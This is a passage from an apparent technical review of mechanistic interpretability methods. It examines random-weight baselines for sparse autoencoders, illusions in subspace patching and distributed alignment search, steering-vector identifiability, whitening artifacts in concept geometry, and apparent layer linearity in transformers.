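The main results come from BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). In the detailed results, the baseline interpretability score is 0.88.

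No single baseline matched this SAE on all three tests. The baseline figures for interpretability and causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on sparse probing. The sparse probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which scored 0.55 on causal editing.

### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

Let r be a decoder vector's random starting direction. At a cosine of 0.8, the trained vector can be

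d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to r. The squares of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1, so d still has length 1. Training can choose u freely, which leaves 36% of the squared length open to learning. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random start is nearly perpendicular to any given feature. The decoder vector can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, nearly 30 times the typical size for random directions.

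Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the random starting vectors is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out close alignment between decoder vectors and arbitrary features, but it doesn't rule out a large learned component in the decoder vectors. They also tried tighter limits, and the table combines those results with results for the fully frozen decoder, all using the same kind of random start.

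| Minimum cosine with random start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The causal editing score falls from 0.73 to 0.56 as the learned component shrinks to zero. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder loses most of the effect. The soft-frozen SAE's good score shows that decoder vectors can be well away from the true features and still support successful edits, but it is not evidence that random directions are enough.

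On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing. One baseline on Llama scored 0.485 despite explaining none of the variance and performing at chance on sparse probing. Because trained SAEs score barely higher than a failed baseline, near-ties between trained SAEs and baselines are almost guaranteed on those layers.

Sparse probing scores hardly change with how freely the decoder can learn, because the probe uses only the latents. The encoder computes these, and it was free to learn in every row of the table. Interpretability scores also depend on when latents are active, not directly on their decoder vectors. The frozen encoder is therefore a better baseline for both tests, and it did worse. About 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, and its sparse probing score was 0.64, no better than the 0.65 from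 individual residual stream entries. With five latents instead of one, its probing score was 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained SAE.

The frozen decoder's score of 0.69 is harder to dismiss. It shows that an encoder can learn useful latents even when the decoder's directions are arbitrary. The score therefore can't be used to establish that an SAE's decoder vectors are the network's own features, although researchers often treat them that way.

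In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the fully trained SAEs outperformed the baselines, using three random seeds for each variant. The trained SAEs had a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Including some weaker versions of the baselines may raise these counts, but tests with three seeds also have little power to detect real differences. Saying that the baselines "match" the trained SAEs overstates these results, although many of the gaps are small.

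Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs. It seems to have drawn no published rebuttal so far. Chanin (2026) cites it without dispute in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a broader audit of the same tests.

### Scores that separate trained from random

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison between trained and random networks on layer 10 of Pythia-1B. SAEs on the trained model did much better at sparse probing than SAEs on the random one. Some of this difference exists without SAEs, since probes on the residual stream reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one. SAEs on the random model did about as well as, or worse than, direct probing of residual stream values.

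The trained model was only slightly more interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Heap and colleagues' because their own judge had to pick out activating passages rather than check marked tokens. But Heap and colleagues also tried the passage test and again found similar scores for trained and random networks.

The random model scored better on one metric, targeted probe perturbation (TPP). This test deletes the latents most relevant to one class of text, such as biographies of dentists, and measures how much more this harms the probe for that class than the probes for other classes. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP between models, because probes on the random model are less accurate to begin with. Chanin's audit also found that TPP scores fell during SAE training on Gemma-2-2B whenever the test deleted 50 or more latents. With ten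 deletions, the scores had almost no correlation with how well SAEs recovered known features in artificial data.

Sparse probing did better in the same audit. With a single latent, its correlation with feature recovery was 0.70 for features that the SAE was large enough to learn and about zero for rarer ones beyond its capacity. But the standard version is noisy. Chanin estimates that the scores of two single runs must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. A version with 113 datasets instead of five lowers this threshold to 0.004, so rerunning the frozen baselines on it could show whether the gap is real.

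Retraining the SAE with a different seed is another way to tell trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found high interpretability scores on a random GPT-2, but the features did not recur across seeds. On the trained GPT-2, they compared 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed. On average, a feature from one SAE had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the others. The best match among 16,384 random directions in the same activation space would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

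The lack of recurrence is puzzling if latents in random networks simply detect tokens, since the token vectors are the same in every run. The reason may be that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the SAE has only 16,384 latents, too few for each token to have its own. Each SAE may then group the tokens differently, whereas training the network gives related tokens similar activations and so favors certain groupings.

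A search without any SAE also distinguished the two kinds of network. Nalagatla and colleagues looked for coherent groups of tokens directly in the residual stream entries of three random models, without choosing concepts in advance. They found only one candidate, a combination of five entries that grouped unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "installed".

Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which random networks did clearly worse. In 2023, Bricken and others at Anthropic found that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This fits the pattern in Pythia, where random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as model size increased. In 2024, a study of board-game models found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers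 than from ones with random weights.

Heap and colleagues attribute the chess result to a difference between games and language. In language, a rare word often stands for a rare concept, so a latent that detects only the word can appear to represent the concept. In a list of chess moves, no single token stands for a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. A network has to compute the positions of the pieces before an SAE can detect the fork in the network's activations.

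## Intervention studies: when patching a subspace must succeed

A probe or an SAE can find a concept in a network's activations even if the network never uses that concept. Researchers therefore intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. If it does, the changed activations affect the output. But many methods train the intervention until it gives the expected output, and a trained intervention can create an effect that the network does not produce on its own.

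*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced the best-known of these methods, distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher writes an algorithm that the network might use, with named intermediate variables. The network processes two inputs, called the base and the source. DAS rotates the activations from both, replaces some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network on it. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's output match the algorithm's output under the corresponding swap of variables. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test cases in which the two outputs match.

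DAS needs the rotation because a variable may not have a neuron of its own. In an example from the same paper, a network computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it answers "true" if the units' values add up to more than 1.8. For the input (0, 1), those values are −0.34 and 0.94. If we try to make p true by copying the first unit's value from the input (1, 1), which is 0.60, the sum rises only to 1.54 and the answer wrongly stays "false". If we undo the rotation first, the coordinates are p and q, and copying the first one correctly changes the answer to "true".

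### Patching along a direction that the output ignores

Each MLP in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers, and a matrix W reduces them to the 768 that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The null space of W therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a patch can succeed by using these directions.

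Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation. Patching along a unit vector v adds (v·Δ)v to the base activation. Now take two perpendicular unit vectors:

- n lies in the null space, but the two inputs differ along it, so n·Δ = c.
- r can change the output, but the inputs do not differ along it, so r·Δ = 0. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant.

Patching along the null-space direction n adds cn, which W maps to zero, and patching along the dormant direction r adds nothing. But patching along v = (n + r)/√2 adds (c/2)(n + r), which W maps to (c/2)Wr. The patch along v therefore changes W's output through r, by an amount that depends on c, the difference along n.

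"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" gives an example in which patching succeeds along a direction the network doesn't normally use. The network copies its input x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching along the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, even though the first coordinate doesn't affect the output and the second is 0 for every input.

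Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task. The model has to name the recipient, who can be the first or second person mentioned in the prompt. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this position information to the residual stream, and that heads in later layers read it and copy the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little.

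Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream, then patched each between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. They measured the log odds, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. A fall of 100% would mean the model gave both names equal probability.

| Patch | Fall in log odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
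| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the trained MLP direction nearly halved the log odds, while patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased them. Removing the direction's null-space part, which has no effect alone, eliminated most of the effect. The test prompts used different names and sentence templates from the training prompts, so this was not ordinary overfitting. By contrast, patching the residual stream direction still lowered the log odds by 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the main name-copying heads cannot read. They regard this direction as faithful to the model's computation.

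Even with the MLP's weights replaced by random matrices, there was a direction with a stronger effect than the one found in the trained MLP. The rest of the model was still trained, so this doesn't show that the patch would work in a fully random network. But a successful patch inside this MLP is no evidence that it learned anything about name positions.

Makelov and colleagues expect directions along which patching works in any unused MLP that sits between two parts of a network communicating through the residual stream. If the MLP's output matrix W has full rank, some direction in the MLP's activations can write whatever the later part reads. The MLP also receives the signal as part of its input, and its activations usually still separate the two cases after projection onto the null space of W, which gives a second direction. Patching along a mixture of the two directions then works.

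The argument also applies to editing facts. ROME, a well-known method, changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to W, and earlier researchers noticed that it works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with changes along a single activation direction. Without the null-space part of that direction, the new fact gained almost no probability. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model stored the fact.

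### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that the pattern is common, but regard it as a fact about the geometry of representations. The directions along which activations vary across inputs need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next matrix, so a good direction for a concept can also have a large component in that null space.

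They support this with the copying network. The third coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the faithful direction fails the test for illusions.

This result depends on the length of the remainder, which is less than 1. If we rescale the remainder to length 1, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the direction passes, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the failure worse. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, so the test can't be used to distinguish the two here. Both pass because this network's output depends on only one direction and every remainder lies along it. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where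 the remainder can point anywhere in a 768-dimensional space. Makelov and colleagues did rescale it there.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP result needs explaining. GPT-2 Small solves about 92% of these prompts, so they read a patch that flips 4.2% of the answers as a failure to find any structure. They warn that a percentage fall in log odds can exaggerate tiny changes. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds fall by half while the model's behavior stays the same. The warning is fair, but the change in GPT-2 was larger. Its log odds average 3.5, which means odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in log odds reduces those odds to about 6.5 to 1.

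Their objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and many directions could do that.

The two groups still disagree about what counts as structure in a network. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that patching along one would reveal it, but they find it implausible that this happens in every MLP along the path. They also acknowledge that their view treats MLPs and attention heads as meaningful units, since in rotated coordinates the misleading direction in the copying network looks like the faithful one. The random-weight result supports Makelov and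 colleagues on what training put into the MLP, but it doesn't settle whether an explanation of the model should include a pathway that the model could use but normally doesn't.

### Alignment maps that carry out the algorithm themselves

DAS can only rotate activations. The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm can match any network allows any invertible function, applied layer by layer, in place of the rotation. It rests on five assumptions:

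- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the same task as the algorithm.

The proof relies on the freedom to choose the function that relabels activations. This function stores the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and the rest of the information about the input in the spare coordinates. Swapping in a new value for the variable can produce a combination that no real input produces. The function can map that combination to any activation, including one that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The function therefore implements the algorithm itself,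 and the perfect score gives no information about how the network solves the task.

The last assumption excludes networks with random weights, so the theorem does not explain why the method also worked on them in experiments that used reversible neural networks as alignment maps. In one experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that both pairs held equal vectors or both held unequal ones. The most complex maps scored above 80% before the network had any training. In another, Pythia-410M began to solve indirect object identification only around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including step 0. Maps also scored perfectly on versions with random weights of two smaller Pythia models that never learn the task.

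All of the maps failed on an algorithm that copies the first vector in the equality task, scoring around 50%. The paper attributes this to the maps' limited capacity, since the activations did seem to contain the vector.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes the construction in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data. The learned maps worked on unseen prompts, but their accuracy was low when the training and test prompts had no names in common. Testing on new names would therefore have shown that the perfect scores on random language models depended on familiar names, which testing on new sentences alone did not reveal.

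Restricting the maps to linear functions makes the score depend on training again. On Pythia-410M, linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained, and their progress over training resembled the model's own. In the equality task, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones for two of the three algorithms, and nonlinear maps removed this difference. The linear result can help a researcher locate a variable if the network encodes that variable linearly. The paper describes this assumption as intuitively appealing but has no formal justification for it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task.

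### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Patching a single learned direction, the simplest linear intervention, can also outperform patching the whole state. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare each learned patch with a whole-state patch, which copies the entire activation from source to base at the same place. The whole-state patch is not trained, so it measures what the network itself passes on from that point.

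Let Δ again be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the activation. To first order, meaning that we treat the rest of the network as linear over this change, the whole-state patch changes the log odds by w·Δ. A patch along a unit vector d changes them by (w·d)(d·Δ). For a complete set of perpendicular unit vectors d₁, …, d_D,

(w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + … + (w·d_D)(d_D·Δ) = w·Δ.

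The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

To find the best direction, let θ be the angle between w and Δ, and place d between them at an angle φ from Δ. Its effect is

|w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½|w||Δ| [cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)],

which is largest halfway between them, at φ = θ/2. The whole-state effect is |w||Δ| cos θ. If this is positive, dividing the largest effect by it gives

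best direction / whole state = (1 + 1/cos θ)/2.

If cos θ = 0.2 (θ ≈ 78°), the ratio is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. If patching the whole state moves the log odds by 1, patching the best direction moves them by 3, and patching the remaining directions together moves them by −2. The larger effect results from the angle, so it is not evidence of a cleaner concept.

The dormant pathway is closely related. When w and Δ are perpendicular, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the best direction has an effect of ½|w||Δ|. In the copying network, cos θ is about 0.32, so patching along the best direction has about 2.1 times the effect of patching the whole state. Patching along that direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of about 9.3, which neither input would produce.

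DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, so it favors directions that overshoot the effect of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They patched the last activation before the output, where a whole-state patch has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect per model was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large. When they changed only the loss, to a squared error with the whole-state effect as its target, DAS started from the same directions and ended a median of 3.0% away from that effect.

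The formula was accurate as well. For tasks with only two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle before training any direction and used it to predict the largest effect. In the thirteen models to which the formula applies directly, the typical error was 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model. The median angle was 79.7°, so a ratio above 3 is normal. Indirect object identification with twenty names was an exception. Even the best single direction had a smaller effect there than the whole state, but subspaces of 16 or more dimensions had a larger one.

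New test data removes the perfect scores from nonlinear maps, but not this kind of inflation. On indirect object identification with two names, DAS overshot in all 13 cases with held-out templates. But the excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences.

At earlier layers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the whole-state effect at each location separately. In six small models, the DAS effect was significantly larger at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. For example, at the word "cherished" in a film review, in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state produced about 10% of the effect of switching the entire review, while patching the DAS direction produced 86%. Nearly all of the excess disappeared when they held the later attention weights fixed, so the patch had worked mainly by making later tokens attend to that word. At 4,300 locations,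 DAS had an effect even though the whole state had no significant positive one, but most of these effects were small.

Inflated effects have influenced published rankings of methods. The benchmark CausalGym compares methods on 29 language tasks by how far their patches move the log odds. DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the base and source token positions, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS outscored whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After they corrected the code and retrained DAS, it still outscored whole-state patching on all 19 affected tasks at the five model sizes they tested.

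CausalGym also subtracts each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS beat the whole state on the median task only at the two smallest of nine model sizes, so its lead in the main ranking is weak evidence that it locates concepts better. The re-analysis supported other conclusions. CausalGym had traced how information travels through a model when a word such as "ever" depends on an earlier "no", and Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same path when they rebuilt the map for Pythia-1B.

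Patching the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also produces a larger fall than patching the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. The extra 17 points are not additional evidence for the direction, but they don't show that it is wrong. Other evidence supports it, such as its cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive.

### Does the output ignore most of activation space?

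To first order, adding a steering vector v to an activation changes the logits by Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to that activation. If J maps some vector v₀ to zero, then v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect, so testing the output can't show which one is the model's direction for a concept. In steering, the researcher chooses how much of the vector to add, so the null-space component doesn't affect the result as it does in a patch, where it helps determine that amount.

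Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude from this argument that steering vectors are not unique. They estimate that 86 to 94% of activation space in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B does not affect the output. The algebra is correct, but the percentages do not measure J.

To find directions that the output ignores, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations for 200 prompts and computed their covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. They counted the singular values above 0.01 and treated all remaining directions as invisible. But this method only measures how activations vary, and a dormant direction can change the output even though activations do not vary along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between low variation and having no effect on the output.

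The number of prompts alone guarantees most of the result. After centering, 200 activations span at most 199 dimensions, so in Llama, which has a width of 4,096, at least 95% of the space would count as invisible whatever the model had learned. The measured ranks were 57 to 63 for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen, so the activations were more concentrated than the sample size requires. But the printed percentages do not follow from the paper's formula. A rank of 57 out of 4,096 leaves 98.6% of the space invisible, but the paper prints 94.3%, which is what dividing by 1,000 would give.

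There is also direct evidence against a large invisible space. Makelov and colleagues looked for directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 that every later component ignores and found none. Venkatesh and Kurapath's logit measurements also support this. They added a random vector perpendicular to v and of the same length. The logits then moved 54 to 105% as much as they had when v was first added, depending on the model and trait.

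They stress instead that this shift was smaller than the one from replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Geometry also predicts this. Adding a perpendicular vector of length |v| moves the activation by |v|, while replacing v with a nearly perpendicular vector of that length moves it by about √2|v|. If the logits were equally sensitive to every direction, the ratio of the two shifts would be 1/√2, or 0.71. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama, so only Llama's were clearly below this baseline.

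The behavioral results support the narrower conclusion that many vectors can steer a trait about equally well even though they change the logits in other ways. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular unit vectors to v and scored the generated text for traits such as formality and politeness. On average, the scores differed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues' vectors for out-of-context reasoning, which differed from seed to seed, are better evidence because training had optimized each one for the task.

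## Re-analyses of claims about concept geometry and layer linearity

Patching tests one direction or subspace at a time. Two widely discussed 2024 papers made broader claims, one about how a language model arranges its concepts and the other about how each layer transforms its input. Algebra guarantees part of each result, and later work has tested how much of the result remains without that part.

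### Right angles and simplices in the output vectors

In a language model, a token's logit is the dot product of the final activation with that token's output vector. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied these vectors in Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and a width of 2,048. They estimated one vector ℓ for each concept from the output vectors of its words, and reported that hierarchies appear as right angles:

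ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a perpendicular vector that narrows "animal" to "mammal". The reasoning was that pushing the model toward animal words should not change the relative odds of mammal and bird words.

They also reported that the members of a category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a simplex, the simplest shape with a given number of corners (a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four). This is almost guaranteed, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. The theory also predicts that the words themselves gather at the corners, which is not guaranteed, and in practice they are somewhat scattered.

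Park and colleagues measured these angles after whitening, which here centers the vectors and gives every direction the same variance:

g = C^(−1/2) (γ − average γ),

where γ is a token's output vector and C is the covariance matrix of all of them. They had a reason to change the angles. If we multiply all output vectors by an invertible matrix and compensate in the final activations, the model's predictions stay the same, so the original angles have no special status.

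But whitening also fixes some results in advance. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) lists identities that hold for any data whitened with its own covariance. One is that the average squared length equals the dimension d. If the average length is m, the standard deviation of the lengths must therefore be √(d − m²).

### What whitening does to angles

Let the n vectors be the rows of a matrix X, and leave out the centering for now. Up to a constant, the inner products of the whitened vectors form the matrix

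P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ,

with a pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse if n is smaller than d. This is a projection matrix, which means that P² = P. If n ≤ d and the vectors are independent, P is an n × n matrix of full rank, and the only projection matrix of full rank is the identity. Every pair of whitened vectors is then exactly orthogonal. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart before whitening and 90° apart afterwards. Centering the vectors first would make every cosine −1/(n − 1), which places the points at the corners of a perfectly regular simplex.

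If n > d, the rank of P is only d, so the vectors cannot all be orthogonal. The diagonal entries of P, called leverages, are the squared lengths of the whitened vectors and add up to d. Suppose they are all equal to d/n. Because P² = P, the squared entries in each row add up to the diagonal entry, d/n. We subtract the diagonal entry's own square, divide by the roughly n other entries, and divide by (d/n)² to turn inner products into cosines. The average squared cosine is then (1 − d/n)/d, so the typical cosine is

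√((1 − d/n)/d).

This holds whatever the vectors were before whitening. Any model with more tokens than dimensions falls under this second case, including Gemma-2B, whose typical cosine would be 0.022, the same as for random directions.

This average still allows tokens with related meanings to have high cosines. With equal leverages, the squared cosines between one token and all the others add up to n/d − 1, or 124 for Gemma-2B. A token could reach that sum if its cosine were 0.5 with 200 related tokens and typically 0.017 with the rest. Whitening therefore makes most pairs of tokens nearly orthogonal, but it doesn't have to erase the similarity between animal words.

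### The same pictures from nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the analysis on categories that should not have this geometry. Plots of joy and sadness words showed the same apparent right angles as the plots of animals. Right angles and simplices also appeared for categories of about 100 unrelated words each, and for animal categories when random vectors replaced the model's output vectors. They concluded that the original results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

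Much of the resemblance comes from how the plots are made. Mammal words help define both the animal axis and the mammal axis, so they score high on both. If a category consists of 100 unrelated, nearly orthogonal vectors, their average has a cosine of about 1/√100 = 0.1 with each of them. That is more than four times the typical cosine of 0.022 for a word outside the category, so even a nonsense category stands apart from the rest of the vocabulary.

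One reader of the critique suspected that random words chosen by a chatbot might not be random enough, and drew tokens from Gemma's vocabulary instead. The simplices appeared again, but they were closer to the center than the ones for animals. This is what we should expect if animal words have something in common. The average of m unit vectors with an average cosine of c has length

√(c + (1 − c)/m).

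For 100 words, this is 0.1 if c = 0 and 0.33 if c = 0.1. So the distance of the corners from the center is evidence about the model, even though the shape is not.

Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness used vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, but none for joy. When he estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions. Golechha and colleagues had expected opposites to have a negative cosine. Park and colleagues argued that the same context can make both joy words and sadness words more likely, and a positive cosine is consistent with the two vectors sharing an emotion component.

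Park also found a cosine of 0.68 between ℓ_sadness and ℓ_sadness − ℓ_joy, which would be zero if the two concepts were hierarchically related. For two unrelated vectors of equal length, this cosine is 1/√2, about 0.71. High-dimensional geometry alone therefore does not produce the right angle between a parent concept and the difference between child and parent.

### Right angles from nested word lists

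Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines, and a revised version added several. The paper covers 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

One baseline replaced the true parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from zero. This was bound to happen, since subtracting an unrelated vector of equal length gives a cosine of about −0.71. The baseline rules out the simplest high-dimensional explanation, but it is a weak test.

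Another baseline shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, which destroys their meaning. The right angles survived because every mammal word is also an animal word, and shuffling keeps the lists nested. For example, a shuffled child category might contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent might contain those three plus the vectors for "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

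A simplified case shows why nesting is enough. Suppose the token vectors are orthogonal with length 1, and each concept vector is the average of its words. If the parent has m words, its squared length is 1/m. Its dot product with the child vector is also 1/m, however many of the m words the child contains. Therefore

ℓ_parent · (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) = 1/m − 1/m = 0.

To break the nesting, Park and colleagues estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words. The cosine stayed near zero for the real output vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones, which they point out is large in a high-dimensional space. The simplified case predicts this value. With 70% of its words, the parent's squared length rises to 1/(0.7m), while its dot product with the child still averages 1/m. If the parent has two and a half times as many words as the child, the cosine is −0.21.

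If animal words share a direction, averages over different samples of them nearly agree, so the real vectors avoid this shift. The most direct evidence for such a direction comes from held-out words. Park and colleagues estimated each concept vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for all other words. Held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0, but after shuffling, held-out members also scored near 0. Sibling concepts such as mammal and bird had similar vectors before shuffling but not after.

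Words in the same category therefore share a component of similar strength in Gemma-2B's output vectors, and neither whitening nor nested lists can explain this. The right angle adds little to that finding. If all animal words have the same component along ℓ_animal, the average mammal word has it too, and subtracting ℓ_animal removes that component, leaving a vector at a right angle to ℓ_animal.

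Park and colleagues also tested an intervention, adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors to the final activation. This raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the difference between mammal and reptile logits by only −0.06 on average, though with a standard deviation of 1.2. But in any context, the change in a token's logit is the dot product of the added vector with that token's output vector. The result therefore follows from the geometry and is not independent evidence about how the model works.

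### Hierarchy in word statistics

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers an explanation for what remains. Nava and Wyart found that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur near each other in text. They then worked out what this implies for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it.

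Take four words: "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree". Let a be the entry for a word with itself in the normalized table of co-occurrences, b the entry for related pairs such as bird and fish, and c the entry for unrelated pairs such as bird and flower. The table's eigenvalues give the variance of the word vectors along each split:

- animals against plants: a + b − 2c
- bird against fish: a − b

The first is larger whenever b > c. Broad divisions therefore come before finer ones in PCA. Nava and Wyart proved this for larger binary trees, confirmed it in word2vec, and found the same order in Gemma 2B's output vectors.

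This geometry is not guaranteed in the sense used here, because a model trained on text with different word statistics would have a different geometry. But much simpler methods also produce it, so it is weak evidence for Park and colleagues' more ambitious idea that the model represents concepts separately so that one can be changed without affecting the others.

### Layers that look linear because they change little

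Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported that the activations at one layer are almost a linear function of those at the layer before, with a score of 0.99. They examined models from several families, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. To compute the score, they centered the activations before and after a layer, scaled each set to a total squared size of 1 and called the results X and Y. The score is

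1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²,

which is the share of the variance that the best linear map A can explain.

A layer with a skip connection turns an activation x into x + f(x). A linear map can copy x, so the best linear fit has an error no larger than f(x). Suppose f(x) is uncorrelated with x and has a tenth of its standard deviation. The variance of the sum is then 1.01 times that of x, and the fit leaves at most 0.01/1.01 of it unexplained. The linearity score, which is the share of variance explained, is therefore at least 0.99, even if f(x) is pure noise. If f(x) has a fifth of the standard deviation of x, the score is at least 0.96, and if it has half, at least 0.80.

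Razzhigaev and colleagues recognized this effect. They found that the blocks' outputs were small compared with the residual stream, and when they subtracted each layer's input from its output, the linearity score dropped considerably. The 0.99 score therefore mostly reflects how little one layer changes the stream. The same algebra applies to any network with skip connections whose layers make small changes, although they describe the linearity in their abstract as exclusive to transformer decoders, the kind of model that generates text one token at a time.

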